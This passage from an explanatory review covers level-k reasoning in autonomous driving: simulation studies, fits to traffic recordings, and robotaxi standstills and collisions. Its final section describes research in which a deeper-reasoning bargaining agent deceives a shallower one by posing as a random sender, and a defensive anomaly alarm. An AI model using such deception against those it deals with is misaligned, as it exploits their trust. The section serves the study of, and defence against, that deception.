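Working out each level takes time because a car must first compute the level below for every other car. Tian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate the computed decisions, and it matched them in 97.8 percent of new cases. Their first training method used only situations that a correctly driven car gets into. A network trained that way could make a small error that put the car in an unfamiliar position, and then make a large one. In one run, it failed to steer around the island of a roundabout. The final version also learned from situations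 that the network's own errors had caused.

### Collisions, standstills and the number of cars

Tian and colleagues simulated level-1 and level-2 cars because laboratory experiments suggest that most people reason at one of these depths. With three cars, the outcomes follow the same pattern as in the two-car table. Three level-1 cars at a T-junction all wait for one another. Three level-2 cars collide at four-way crossings, T-junctions and roundabouts. When a level-2 car meets two level-1 cars, it goes first, which resolves the conflict.

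The researchers chose the starting positions in these examples to show the failures. With random starting positions, cars of the same level did not always fail, presumably because they often arrived at slightly different times. Across 2,000 runs per setting, a level-2 car among other level-2 cars still had the lowest success rate of any combination. Adding cars lowered the success rate in every combination. Roundabouts had the highest success rates of the three layouts.

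In *Act to Reason*, Köprülü and Yıldız (2021) tested how wrong assumptions about how deeply other drivers reason affect crashes on a simulated highway with an on-ramp. They ran 1,050 simulations for each pairing, with 4 to 28 cars on the road, and counted the runs in which the test car crashed.

| The other cars | Level-1 test car | Level-2 test car | Level-3 test car |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level below the test car | 1.5% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
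| Same level as the test car | 20.7% | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| Random mix of levels 0 to 3 | 37.1% | 3.9% | 6.1% |

A car does best when the other cars reason one level below it, as it expects. When they reason at its own level instead, collisions become about fourteen times as frequent for a level-1 car, three times for a level-2 car and less than twice for a level-3 car.

These level-1 cars crash into each other, while those of Tian and colleagues wait for each other. "Level-1" describes different drivers in the two studies because their level-0 cars differ. On the ramp, a level-0 car brakes when it gets too close to the car in front, and it merges, partly at random, when the gap is large enough. Ninety percent of the level-1 car's crashes in mixed traffic were collisions with the car in front, which suggests that it misjudged how that car would move more often than who would give way.

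### Testing software against these drivers

Whether a control program passes its test can depend on how deeply the simulated drivers around it reason. Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*, simulated a three-lane highway on which level-0 cars never changed lanes and kept their speed unless they got too close to the car in front. The level-1 and level-2 drivers learned by trial and error in traffic one level below their own. They could see only five neighbouring cars, and could tell only whether each was close, at a medium distance or far away, and whether it was getting closer.

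Li and colleagues used this traffic to test two control programs from the literature. One looks two actions ahead and assumes that all other cars will keep their lane and speed. The other prepares for the worst that the two cars behind it might do. In traffic made up only of level-0 cars, no other car entered either program's safety zone. When the traffic was 10 percent level-0, 60 percent level-1 and 30 percent level-2 drivers, both programs had frequent violations.

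With 20 cars on the road, the two-step program had a violation in 31.8 percent of its 200-second runs. Tuning two of its settings for safety lowered this to 27.5 percent. A violation is any intrusion into a 6-by-2-metre zone around the car, so these figures include near misses. In a typical case, the test car moves left to overtake just as the car in front does the same. The program's assumption about other cars is nearly correct for level-0 drivers but wrong for the rest, so testing with level-0 traffic alone would not have revealed the problem. As traffic increased, the violation rate rose at first, then fell because cars in dense traffic rarely change lanes.

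Tian and colleagues also tested two programs on a model of a Los Angeles neighbourhood with a four-way crossing, a roundabout and two T-junctions. One program speeds its car up unless another car is within a critical distance and their paths cross. In that case, it picks the speed that keeps the two cars farthest apart. A run counted as a standstill if the car hadn't got through the neighbourhood within 300 seconds. With a critical distance of 14 metres, collisions first rose and then fell as traffic grew, while standstills kept rising. The car was safe in heavy traffic mainly because it was always giving way.

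The researchers then varied the critical distance, with 15 other cars on the road, and gave each setting one score combining collisions, standstills and speed. Distances of 6 to 7.5 metres made the car aggressive, which worked well if all the others were level-1 but caused many collisions if some or all were level-2. Distances of 11.5 to 13 metres worked well in any traffic, and larger ones led to standstills. The worst settings in all three kinds of traffic were between 7.5 and 11 metres, where the car was neither clearly aggressive nor clearly cautious.

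A large critical distance can also cause accidents. In one run, the car stopped inside a roundabout for a vehicle that was still far away. A level-2 car coming from the left, which had expected the first car to continue, hit it.

### Estimating another driver's level

The second program estimates the level of each car around it. Every quarter of a second, it works out what a level-1 and a level-2 driver would have done in the other car's position and compares both with what that car did. It then raises the probability of the level that came closer. If that level had probability p, its new probability is

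$$\frac{p + \beta(1-p)}{1 + \beta(1-p)}$$

where β sets how fast the estimate changes. Tian and colleagues used 0.6. Starting from 50 percent, four observations in a row that favour level-2 raise its probability to 77 percent. Two observations that favour level-1 are then enough to make level-1 the more likely again. If both levels would have done the same thing, the estimate stays as it was. The program plans its own actions against whichever level is currently more likely for each car.

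This adaptive program did better than the rule. Its collisions and standstills increased with the number of cars, though collisions rose more slowly beyond 20 cars. Both were least frequent in level-1 traffic and most frequent in level-2 traffic, but the kind of traffic mattered less than for cars with a fixed level. At a single intersection, the adaptive car didn't know in advance which kind of car it would meet, but it succeeded about as often as a level-1 car among level-2 cars or a level-2 car among level-1 cars, the two best combinations.

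Its failures included a long wait at a roundabout, where it and a level-1 car both gave way. Tian and colleagues suggest a larger β, so that the car detects the other's caution sooner. However, this would also make its estimate more sensitive to a single misleading observation.

The test favoured the adaptive car. The other cars were exactly the two kinds of driver that its program can recognise, and they used the same scores and one-second horizon as it did. There was also only one adaptive car on the road, whereas two might keep revising their estimates of each other in step, as the pairs of Follow-the-Leader agents did.

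Sankar and Han (2019), in *Adaptive Robust Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, allow for errors in the estimate. Their car surrounds every other vehicle with a margin of uncertainty and chooses the action whose worst-case result within that margin is best. Part of the margin covers errors in predicting how vehicles move. The rest covers errors about the driver and shrinks as the probability that the driver is level-0 (again, aggressive) falls. The car starts with that probability at 1 for every driver and lowers it only when the others behave cautiously.

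They tested this with a car changing lanes between other cars on a highway. Without any margin, the car crashed in 21 percent of runs and completed the lane change in 78 percent. With a margin that never shrinks, it crashed in 1 percent and completed the lane change in 75 percent, and in most of the remaining runs it stayed in its lane. With the shrinking margin, it crashed in 2 percent and completed the lane change in 93 percent. All the other drivers in this test were level-1, so shrinking the margin was never a mistake.

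Neither study included a driver who fits none of the levels, but under their update rules, even a poor match raises the probability of the closer of two levels. Suppose a level-1 driver would brake hard, at 5 metres per second squared, and a level-2 driver would accelerate at 2.5. A driver who eases off the accelerator while looking at a phone, slowing at 2.5, is closer to level-1. After a few such observations, the program would classify this driver as cautious and expect them to give way. Sankar and Han's car would also reduce its margin around that driver. Adding a third possibility, "neither", would avoid this, but both programs divide all the probability between two levels.

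Köprülü and Yıldız trained a "dynamic" car to choose every half second, from what it sees at that moment, whether to act as level-1, level-2 or level-3, without estimating other cars' levels. In mixed traffic it crashed in 1.5 percent of runs, compared with 3.9 percent for the best fixed level. Among other dynamic cars it crashed in 1.2 percent. However, the dynamic car had trained in mixed traffic, while each fixed level had trained only in traffic one level below, so some of its advantage may come from more varied practice.

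### Intersections where every car runs the same planner

*Scalable and Safe Multi-Agent Coordination with Reconstructed Level-k Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the levels to coordinate self-driving cars rather than to imitate people. Four or eight cars approach an intersection at the same distance from its centre, and all run the same program. Each car's level-0 plan is only a first draft, which assumes that the other cars keep their current speed and leaves plenty of room. Each car then drives at level-1 or level-2, depending on how complicated its situation is.

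Lin (2026), in *Safety-Critical Decision Making and Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow on the same system, gives the formula for that choice:

$$C = \frac{w_p}{d} + w_d\,\rho + w_c\,N$$

Here d is the car's distance from the centre, ρ is the number of cars nearby, N is the number of predicted conflicts, and the three w's are weights. A car whose score C exceeds a threshold reasons at level-2, and the others reason at level-1. Each car then looks for a good plan with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which tries many sequences of actions and devotes most of the search to the promising ones.

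Lin and colleagues compared this planner with three others. One treats the encounter as a game between a leader and followers, one looks for a Nash equilibrium, and one uses tree search without levels.

| Planner | Collisions, four cars | Collisions, eight cars | Cars that got through, eight cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader and followers | 18.2% | 47.8% | 34.7% |
| Nash equilibrium | 14.1% | 35.2% | 53.1% |
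| Tree search without levels | 10.7% | 21.6% | 65.1% |
| Tree search with levels | 0% | 0% | 95.3% |

The thesis also reports no collisions for the new planner with eight cars, with 95 to 98 percent getting through, while the other methods had collision rates of 15 to 35 percent. The results clearly favour the new planner, but the four-car comparison used ten trials and the eight-car comparison forty, so the planner's true collision rate could still be several percent.

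It is less clear that the levels keep the cars apart. Lin and colleagues say that different levels break the symmetry by creating an implicit order. But if the cars are in perfectly symmetric positions, the formula gives them all the same score and so the same level. Something else must first make their situations differ. With eight cars, for example, half may turn left while the others go straight. In the thesis, each car's starting position is also shifted at random by up to 5 centimetres.

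Level-0 drivers are cautious, and the best response to a cautious driver at a crossing is to go, so two level-1 cars should both go and collide. Lin and colleagues argue that caution instead builds up from level to level, because each level plans around the generous distances kept by the one below. According to the thesis, this is not firmly guaranteed at the higher levels. The program also rejects any action that leads to a predicted collision, so the levels are not the only source of safety. But in the thesis, the tree search without levels makes the same kind of check and still crashes, so the level-based planner's better predictions of the other cars probably also help.

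When simulated human drivers made up half the traffic, collisions stayed below 2 percent. The thesis predicts those drivers' behavior with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how a driver follows the car ahead, and adjusts it to each driver's style.

### How well the levels fit recorded traffic

A simulator can help find faults even if its drivers are unrealistic. But a car that uses the same driver model to predict people needs the model to be accurate, and there is little evidence that it is.

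Tian and colleagues compared their simulated cars with recordings from a real T-junction. They closely reproduced two scenes, each with one level-2 car and one or two level-1 cars. Average speed also changed with the number of cars in a similar way in the simulation and in 56 recorded scenes, although the real drivers were faster. The two matching scenes show that people sometimes drive like this, but not how often they do.

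Köprülü and Yıldız took the road layout and the typical speeds and gaps from recordings of Interstate 80 in California. They call their dynamic car more realistic because it crashes less, but they don't compare its actions with those of the recorded drivers. Their results are still some evidence against modeling people as fixed level-1 drivers, since human drivers don't crash in 37 percent of encounters at a ramp.

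Yaldiz and Yildiz (2022), in *Modeling Human Driver Interactions Using an Infinite Policy Space Through Gaussian Processes*, made a more direct comparison, using recordings from the US-101 highway. For each situation that a driver met often enough, they counted how often the driver took each action. They then used a statistical test to check whether these frequencies differed from the model's predictions by more than chance would explain. If the frequencies didn't, the situation counted as fitted.

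Their own model allows levels between the whole numbers. Suppose that in some situation a level-0 driver turns right 80 percent of the time and a level-1 driver 15 percent of the time. A driver who turns right 40 percent of the time fits neither, but could fit a level between 0 and 1. A statistical method called a Gaussian process estimates the action probabilities between the whole levels.

| Model | Average share of a driver's situations fitted |
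|---|---|
| Levels 0, 1, 2 and 3, rough distances and speeds | 34.75% |
| Levels 0, 1, 2 and 3, exact distances and speeds | 72.72% |
| Any level from 0 to 3, rough distances and speeds | 80.30% |

These are shares of situations, not drivers. The largest differences in the table are between the first model and the other two. More detailed observations improved the fit of the four whole levels by 38 percentage points, which means that much of the original misfit was unrelated to the number of levels.

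Allowing levels in between was bound to improve the fit, because the continuous model includes the whole levels and the researchers searched for the best level separately in each situation. The same person could be at level 0.4 in one situation and level 1.3 in the next. A fairer test would estimate a driver's level in some situations and use it to predict the driver's actions in others. The comparison also included only level-k models. A model in which drivers react only to distances and speeds, without considering what others expect, might have fitted just as well.

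Most estimated levels were below 1.75, most commonly between 1.1 and 1.5. Yaldiz and Yildiz see a resemblance to the guessing game, where people mostly reason at level 1 or level 2. But a level of 1.3 describes a blend of two patterns of action rather than a number of reasoning steps, and an inconsistent or distracted driver could produce the same blend.

They also prove that the best response to a blend of levels is one level above the level with the most weight. In the proof, a driver scores one point for being exactly one level above the other driver and nothing otherwise. This scoring describes driving poorly, because at the two-car crossing a level-1 driver gets past a level-2 driver safely despite being one level below.

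### Reasoning or consideration for others

A driver who gives way may also do so out of consideration. Psychologists measure this with *social value orientation*, the weight that a person gives to others' results compared with their own. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles*, express it as an angle ψ. Leaving safety aside, their driver maximises

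$$\cos(\psi) \times \text{own reward} + \sin(\psi) \times \text{the other driver's reward}$$

A driver with an angle of 0 is selfish, and one at 45 degrees cares equally about both.

Suppose that pulling out in front of another car would save a driver three seconds and delay the other driver by three seconds, and that the other car would certainly brake in time. A selfish driver who knows this pulls out, but a driver with an angle above 45 degrees who knows it waits. A selfish level-1 driver also waits, because it expects the other car not to brake. The last two drivers would look the same in a recording of the traffic.

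This objection affects all the fits to recorded traffic. Every level-k driver needs a list of scores like the one Tian and colleagues use, and Li and colleagues note that the weights may vary with a driver's aggressiveness. A researcher can therefore explain a cautious manoeuvre by changing either the driver's level or the weights. Wang and colleagues also cite direct evidence that preferences matter. In earlier work, adding social value orientation to a game-theoretic model significantly improved its predictions of where human drivers would go.

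One reply is that the two explanations are compatible, because social value orientation describes what a driver wants and the level describes what the driver expects. Wang and colleagues use both to simulate drivers at a highway merge. Their drivers include an inattentive level-0 driver who follows a fixed speed pattern, a selfish level-1 driver, and level-2 drivers with social value orientation angles from 0 to 90 degrees. They report that these drivers exposed a wider range of weaknesses in the software under test than other evaluation methods did.

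For such tests, it may not matter why a simulated driver waits, as long as the simulator includes drivers who do. Tian and colleagues use the levels to represent driving styles. The reason matters more when a car has to predict what a waiting driver will do next. A driver who waited for fear of a collision should go once the other car has clearly stopped, while a considerate driver may still let the other car go first.

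In laboratory games, researchers can separate such explanations by asking players what they expect, as Gill and Rosokha did, but traffic recordings contain only positions and speeds. Researchers could still look for encounters in which the other car has already stopped, because the two explanations predict different behaviour there, but none of these studies did.

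## Self-driving cars and human drivers on real roads

People involved in a crash can say afterward what they expected, which is information a traffic recording lacks. In one well-documented case, a self-driving car that Google was testing struck a public bus in a minor collision in Mountain View, California, on 14 February 2016. Google then disclosed what its software had predicted.

### The car, the bus and the sandbags

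The car, a Lexus carrying a test driver, was going to turn right off a major boulevard. The right-hand lane was wide enough for one row of cars turning and another going straight. According to GovTech, Google's cars had always kept to the middle of their lane until a few weeks earlier, when the company changed this to avoid annoying drivers behind them at lights. The Lexus moved to the right of the queue, came to some sandbags around a storm drain, and stopped.

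When the light turned green, several cars passed the Lexus on the left, followed by the bus. Pritchard (2016) reported in *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus* that the bus's camera footage showed a gap of little more than a car's length between the bus and the vehicle ahead. The Lexus edged into the gap at less than 2 mph and hit the side of the bus, which was travelling at about 15 mph. The crash injured nobody, but it tore the radar off the Lexus.

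| | What they expected | What they did | Source of the expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's software | The bus would yield | Pulled out | Google |
| Test driver | The bus would slow down or stop | Left the software in control | Accident report |
| Bus driver | The Lexus would stay put | Drove on | Google's guess |

The bus driver's expectation has the weakest evidence. In a monthly report quoted by Claims Journal, Google wrote only that it could imagine the driver expecting the car not to move. The footage shows the driver opening his mouth in surprise, which fits that guess, but he would also have been surprised if he had seen the Lexus start to move and expected it to stop.

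Google accepted some responsibility, and the transit agency concluded from the footage that the bus driver was not responsible. The accident report did not address fault. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, thought the Lexus had started moving before the bus began to pass and called the matter "not black and white" (Pritchard, 2016, *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street*).

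The collision can be described as a mismatch in reasoning depth. Suppose the bus driver assumed the stationary Lexus would stay where it was, just as a level-0 car in Tian and colleagues' simulator treats other cars as stationary. The software predicted a level-1 driver, who would foresee the Lexus pulling out and brake for it, which makes the Lexus level-2. The level-0 bus driver and the level-2 Lexus would then both go, and collide.

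But the software may have contained only an estimate of how often vehicles yield to a merging car, and no representation of the bus driver's expectations. That estimate may have been too high for buses. With the payoffs from the two-car crossing, going is better if the chance that the other vehicle also goes is below 15 percent. A program would wrongly pull out, without considering anyone's reasoning, if it put this chance at 10 percent when it was actually 30 percent for buses.

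Google made this simpler kind of correction. The BBC's *Google self-driving car hits a bus* (2016) reports that the company changed its software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. This would reduce such collisions under either explanation, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. A wrong estimate seems the better explanation for now, because it assumes less about the software and the bus driver. The test driver made the same mistake, so the error wasn't unique to machines.

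The software's records could help settle the question. The test driver had seen the bus about three seconds before the impact. If the predicted chance of yielding rose during those seconds because the Lexus had begun to move, the program was modelling a driver who reacts to the car. If it depended only on the bus's speed and the size of the gap, the program was using how often drivers yield in such conditions. California law required Google to keep the data from just before and after the collision, but the public accounts include only the prediction that the bus would yield.

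Researchers could also watch how bus drivers treat cars stopped at the kerb. If bus drivers' expectations matter, they should yield more often when they can see an obstacle that will force the car to pull out than when the car looks parked. If they just yield less than other drivers, the obstacle should make little difference. The most direct evidence would be the bus driver's account of what he expected.

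Most crashes leave investigators even less evidence. *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (2018), a literature survey, notes that traffic reports describe the elements of an accident in good detail but can't establish the underlying reasons. Investigators can measure speeds, positions and damage, but to identify a depth mismatch they would also need to know what each party predicted, how confident it was, and what it thought the other had noticed.

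### Cars that wait too long

Google's cars had the opposite problem earlier. In a 2009 test, one could not get through a four-way stop, where every driver must stop and then take turns. According to Rear View Safety's *Google's Driverless Cars Run Into Problem*, a repost of a 2015 *New York Times* article, the car kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, while they kept inching forward to gain an advantage.

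The other drivers did move, so this wasn't the standstill of two level-1 drivers. The software seems to have treated the legal rule as a prediction of what people do. It took a full stop as the sign that another driver would let it go, but the other drivers never stopped fully.

By 2014, Google's cars inched forward too. Nathaniel Fairfield, who led a team fixing problems found in road tests, explained why in *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential* (Johnson, 2014). If a car always yields, he said, "basically everybody will just stomp on you all day." Inching forward makes other drivers expect the car to go, which gives them a reason to wait. It doesn't improve the car's predictions of what those drivers will do.

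Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, has gone further. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that Waymo's cars used to yield when they reached a stop sign at the same time as another car. More recently, one at a multilane four-way stop in San Francisco accelerated alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive become disruptive. He said this was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco.

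In Tian and colleagues' simulations, a rule-based car did worst at settings between clearly cautious and clearly aggressive. A fleet that moves from one style to the other might pass through those settings, though no published road data seem to show whether Waymo's did. Waymo's overall safety record is good, and the company estimates that its cars had spared at least 841 people an injury over 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. That total combines older and newer software, so it can't show how assertiveness affected the risk.

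### Robotaxis in each other's way

More assertive driving has not ended the standstills, some of which involve only robotaxis. The problem predates the current fleets. In 2023, about 20 cars from Cruise, a General Motors company, jammed a street in Austin, Texas, some facing each other, according to InsideEVs' *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Causes Gridlock On Austin Street*.

Many standstills have little to do with misjudging another driver's reasoning. On 6 December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. According to ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco*, two of them appeared to have hit each other, and the third, coming the other way, appeared to have stopped when it sensed them. InsideEVs reported that someone who looked like a Waymo technician then got into one car and moved it.

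Two weeks later, on 20 December, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in the city. Some Waymos stopped in the middle of intersections, and the company paused its service until the next afternoon, according to Fortune (2025). Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* quotes Waymo's explanation that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask for confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark signals that day, but the requests piled up faster than the company could answer them.

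The cars therefore had a suitable rule but sometimes waited for permission to apply it. Smith, a legal scholar, also notes that some robotaxis blocked others, and suggests the jam may have been hard to clear because the system treated each car as independent. A company that controls all the cars could tell one to back up first, much as the seating rule ended the deadlock among the dining philosophers.

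Cars from different companies can't rely on a common owner. In October 2026, a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox met on a narrow Austin street with parked cars on both sides. According to 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese report based on a bystander's video, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried to reverse out of its way. After several moves back and forth, they were still stuck.

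At the two-car crossing, it is enough for one car to go and the other to give way. It wasn't enough on this street, perhaps because the third car and the parked ones left little room for giving way. Another explanation, from Herger's *First Robotaxi Triell* (2026), is that the cars learned to deal with erratic human drivers, and robotaxis are erratic in a different way. That is plausible, but a video shows only how the cars moved. Testing it would require comparing what each company's software predicted with what the other cars did.

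In another Austin standoff, in early November, a Cybercab passenger said that a Waymo had turned into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab while a second Waymo came up behind. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) uses the passenger's photographs to show that the Cybercab had no way out in either direction, so better prediction would hardly have helped.

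Identical software can also turn one car's hesitation into a queue. In November, *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) described 23 Waymos lined up behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. The van had apparently stopped in its lane, and a double solid line kept them from passing. A year earlier, Ludwick had given almost the same situation as an example of something Waymos had learned to handle, by crossing the line as a human driver would. Either the cars judged this case differently or they failed to apply what they had learned. Either way, a second Waymo with the same view of the road is likely to make the same choice as the first, so adding more Waymos doesn't make it more likely that one will go round.

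### Taking advantage of a car that always stops

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) formalizes Fairfield's worry about being stomped on by treating an encounter at a crosswalk as a game of *chicken*, in which each side wants the other to give way but a collision is the worst outcome. Pedestrians usually wait for human drivers even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car will be neither, so if it has enough room to brake, a pedestrian can step out and rely on it to stop.

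Suppose that a pedestrian gains 1 point by crossing immediately and loses 10,000 points if hit. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below about 1 in 10,000. Pedestrians can't be that sure that an unknown human driver will stop, but they might come to be that sure of a self-driving car.

A pedestrian can exploit a self-driving car even when the car correctly judges how deeply the pedestrian reasons. The car may predict perfectly that the pedestrian will step out, but it will still stop because a collision is worse than a delay. Reasoning further ahead wouldn't change its choice. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) adds that self-driving cars could exploit one another in the same way, by cutting in and relying on the other car to brake. This would slow traffic in dense cities and perhaps lead more people to walk and cycle.

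The argument requires people to recognise which cars drive themselves. The Drive points out that, under Millard-Ball's own assumptions, pedestrians who can't tell may keep waiting to make sure a car has seen them.

In an online experiment, *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that people took the right of way from a self-driving car in a simplified driving scenario. They repeated this significantly less often when the car adapted its driving to punish them. The researchers did not resolve how punishment would work alongside a real car's built-in safety features. Punishment would also be harder on public roads, where a car seldom meets the same driver twice, so it would have to give the whole fleet a reputation for punishing such behavior.

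*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) looked for the same behaviour in recordings from Waymo's cars. It compared 706 cases of human drivers cutting in front of the Waymo with 3,172 cases of them cutting in front of another human driver nearby.

| | In front of the Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
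| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed advantage of the car cutting in | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

Drivers seem to accept shorter gaps in front of a Waymo, though the difference is small compared with the variation between individual cut-ins. Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may deliberately take gaps that they wouldn't risk with a human driver, or they may have learned that the Waymo brakes smoothly and reliably, so a shorter gap is less dangerous.

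They read the larger speed difference as support for deliberate exploitation, arguing that drivers approach the Waymo faster because they expect it to make room. That seems mistaken, because a car that cuts in at a higher speed is pulling away, which makes a short gap safer. The shortest gaps, where a driver would depend most on the Waymo's braking, were also rarer in front of the Waymo than in front of human drivers.

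The earlier studies that Alhuraish and colleagues cite are also divided. One field experiment found that people accepted smaller gaps around a self-driving car, and the researchers thought people were exploiting the car's defensive driving. Two other studies found that people follow a self-driving car more closely than a human driver. Following closely doesn't make the car in front yield, so trust in its smooth driving explains that result better.

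Comparing marked and unmarked self-driving cars would help show why drivers cut in closer to them. If the reason is what drivers believe about the cars, they should do it less when they can't recognise one. If they do it just as much, the more likely cause is how the car moves or where it leaves space. Researchers would still have to ask drivers why they respond to the marking, because a driver exploiting the car and a driver who trusts its brakes would both do so.

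Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that self-driving cars plan for at least 2 metres of extra margin. But by 2014, Google's cars tended to follow more closely on freeways than some driving manuals advise, to discourage other drivers from cutting in. Extra room protects a car when another driver cuts in, but it may also encourage more drivers to do so. The recordings can't show which effect is larger, because they don't include the same car driving with different margins.

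### What signals and rules replace

Drivers usually avoid these problems without reasoning about each other. At a working traffic light, a driver needs to know only the colour of their own light and that other drivers will probably obey theirs. Going on green and stopping on red is a best response as long as everyone else does the same, so the light sustains a convention. It doesn't matter whether the driver on the other road is level-1 or level-4, and nobody has to guess what a level-0 driver would do.

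Right-of-way rules work the same way if everyone agrees which rule applies. In Mountain View, two rows of traffic shared one wide lane with no marking between the Lexus and the bus, so each side had to predict what the other would do.

When the rules don't settle a conflict, people often resolve it by making eye contact, which driverless cars can't do, according to John Lee, an expert on driver safety at the University of Wisconsin (MPR News, *Driverless cars not smart enough to handle dumb humans*, 2015). A glance shows that the other driver has noticed you, and a wave shows what they will do next. Either can save several steps of guessing. A driverless car has to signal with its movements instead, as Google's cars did by inching forward at four-way stops.

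Traffic rules are a poor guide to what drivers will do when drivers don't follow them. ABA Journal's *How will driverless vehicles resolve right-of-way issues?* compares the self-driving car that got stuck in 2009 to a young lawyer who discovers that formal law and legal practice differ. The car needed to learn the local custom, which it could have done by observing how drivers behave, without working out what they believed.

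Police officers pose a different problem because their directions override the usual signals. A police lieutenant in Austin told the Austin Chronicle that self-driving cars were obeying traffic signals more than officers' directions. On 6 November 2026, a Waymo tried to get past the California Highway Patrol, which was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris. Officers closed the gap and the car fell back into line, according to Potter in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*.

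California regulators banned Waymo from the state's freeways that month, citing a string of incidents. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that on 20 November the company issued a recall, carried out as a software update, over closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic. To obey an officer's raised hand, a car's software must recognise the gesture and rank it above a green light, but it doesn't need to model the officer's beliefs.

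## How a deeper reasoner deceives a shallower one in repeated bargaining

A pedestrian who steps out in front of a self-driving car exploits the fact that the car will stop. An agent can also gain by making another agent believe something false. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) simulated agents that do this while bargaining, and tested a defence for their victims.

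The agents play the *ultimatum game* for 12 rounds. In each round, the sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered. If it refuses, both get nothing for that round.

Refusing can be worthwhile if it leads the sender to offer more. A receiver that refuses five offers and then gets 0.5 in each of the remaining seven rounds earns 3.5 units, while one that accepts 0.1 in all twelve rounds earns 1.2.

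### Senders and receivers at four depths

Alon and colleagues count "depth of mentalising" (DoM) from −1, so their numbers are one lower than the levels used here.

| Their name | Level | Role | What it expects to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoM(−1) | 0 | Sender | Makes no prediction |
| DoM(0) | 1 | Receiver | A level-0 sender |
| DoM(1) | 2 | Sender | A level-1 receiver |
| DoM(2) | 3 | Receiver | A level-2 sender, or a random one |

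There are three types of level-0 sender. One picks each offer at random and ignores the replies. The other two are self-interested. They open with an offer close to zero and raise it when the receiver refuses, but one always keeps at least 0.1 of each unit and the other at least 0.5.

A level-1 receiver tries to work out which type of sender it faces, and can usually tell from the first offer. It refuses a self-interested sender's offers until they are good enough or stop rising. It accepts every offer from a random sender, because refusing would not change the next one.

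### Posing as a random sender

A level-2 sender can simulate the receiver's reasoning, so it knows that the receiver will stop refusing offers once it believes they are random. The sender therefore opens with an offer that a self-interested level-0 sender would rarely make. It then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. The sender gives up some money in the first round but earns more in the other eleven.

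On average, a level-2 sender with a minimum of 0.1 kept 40 percent more than the receiver expected, and one with a minimum of 0.5 kept 70 percent more. If the receiver expected half of each unit, the average offer from a random sender, the first sender would have kept about 0.70 of each unit and the second about 0.85.

The sender reasons one level deeper than the receiver, the same gap as in the pairs that Mu and colleagues found to coordinate best. Those agents shared every reward, so an accurate prediction helped both. Here the sender uses its accurate prediction to exploit the receiver, which loses money.

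The receiver isn't careless with the evidence. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds between two explanations by how much better one of them predicted what happened:

$$\frac{P(\text{random} \mid \text{offers})}{P(\text{selfish} \mid \text{offers})} = \frac{P(\text{offers} \mid \text{random})}{P(\text{offers} \mid \text{selfish})} \times \frac{P(\text{random})}{P(\text{selfish})}$$

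Suppose the receiver initially thinks all three types are equally likely, and the sender opens with 0.4. A random sender makes that offer one time in eleven, while a self-interested sender makes it only about one time in a hundred, given the slight randomness in these agents' choices. This one offer raises the receiver's confidence that the sender is random from 33 percent to about 80 percent.

The low offers that follow don't correct the mistake, because a random sender is equally likely to produce any particular sequence of offers. A long run of low offers is therefore as probable under that explanation as any particular varied sequence of the same length. A statistician testing for randomness would reject it, since only about one random sender in 1.6 million would make eleven offers in a row of 0.2 or less. But a receiver using Bayes' rule only compares the explanations on its list with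 each other, and the list doesn't include a sender that poses as random.

Alon and colleagues see this as a logical limit, since a receiver that could model a deeper agent would have to model itself from the outside. In practice, a designer could loosen the limit by adding to the list a simple sender that opens high and then cuts its offers, without any account of why it does so. The receiver could then recognise this trick, although a level-2 sender that knew the new list might find another.

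### An alarm for opponents that fit no type

The simulated cars that estimated other drivers' levels had a similar gap, because they had no category for a driver who was neither level-1 nor level-2. Alon and colleagues fill it with an alarm, which they call the ℵ-mechanism after the Hebrew letter aleph. After every offer, the receiver does the following for each type on its list:

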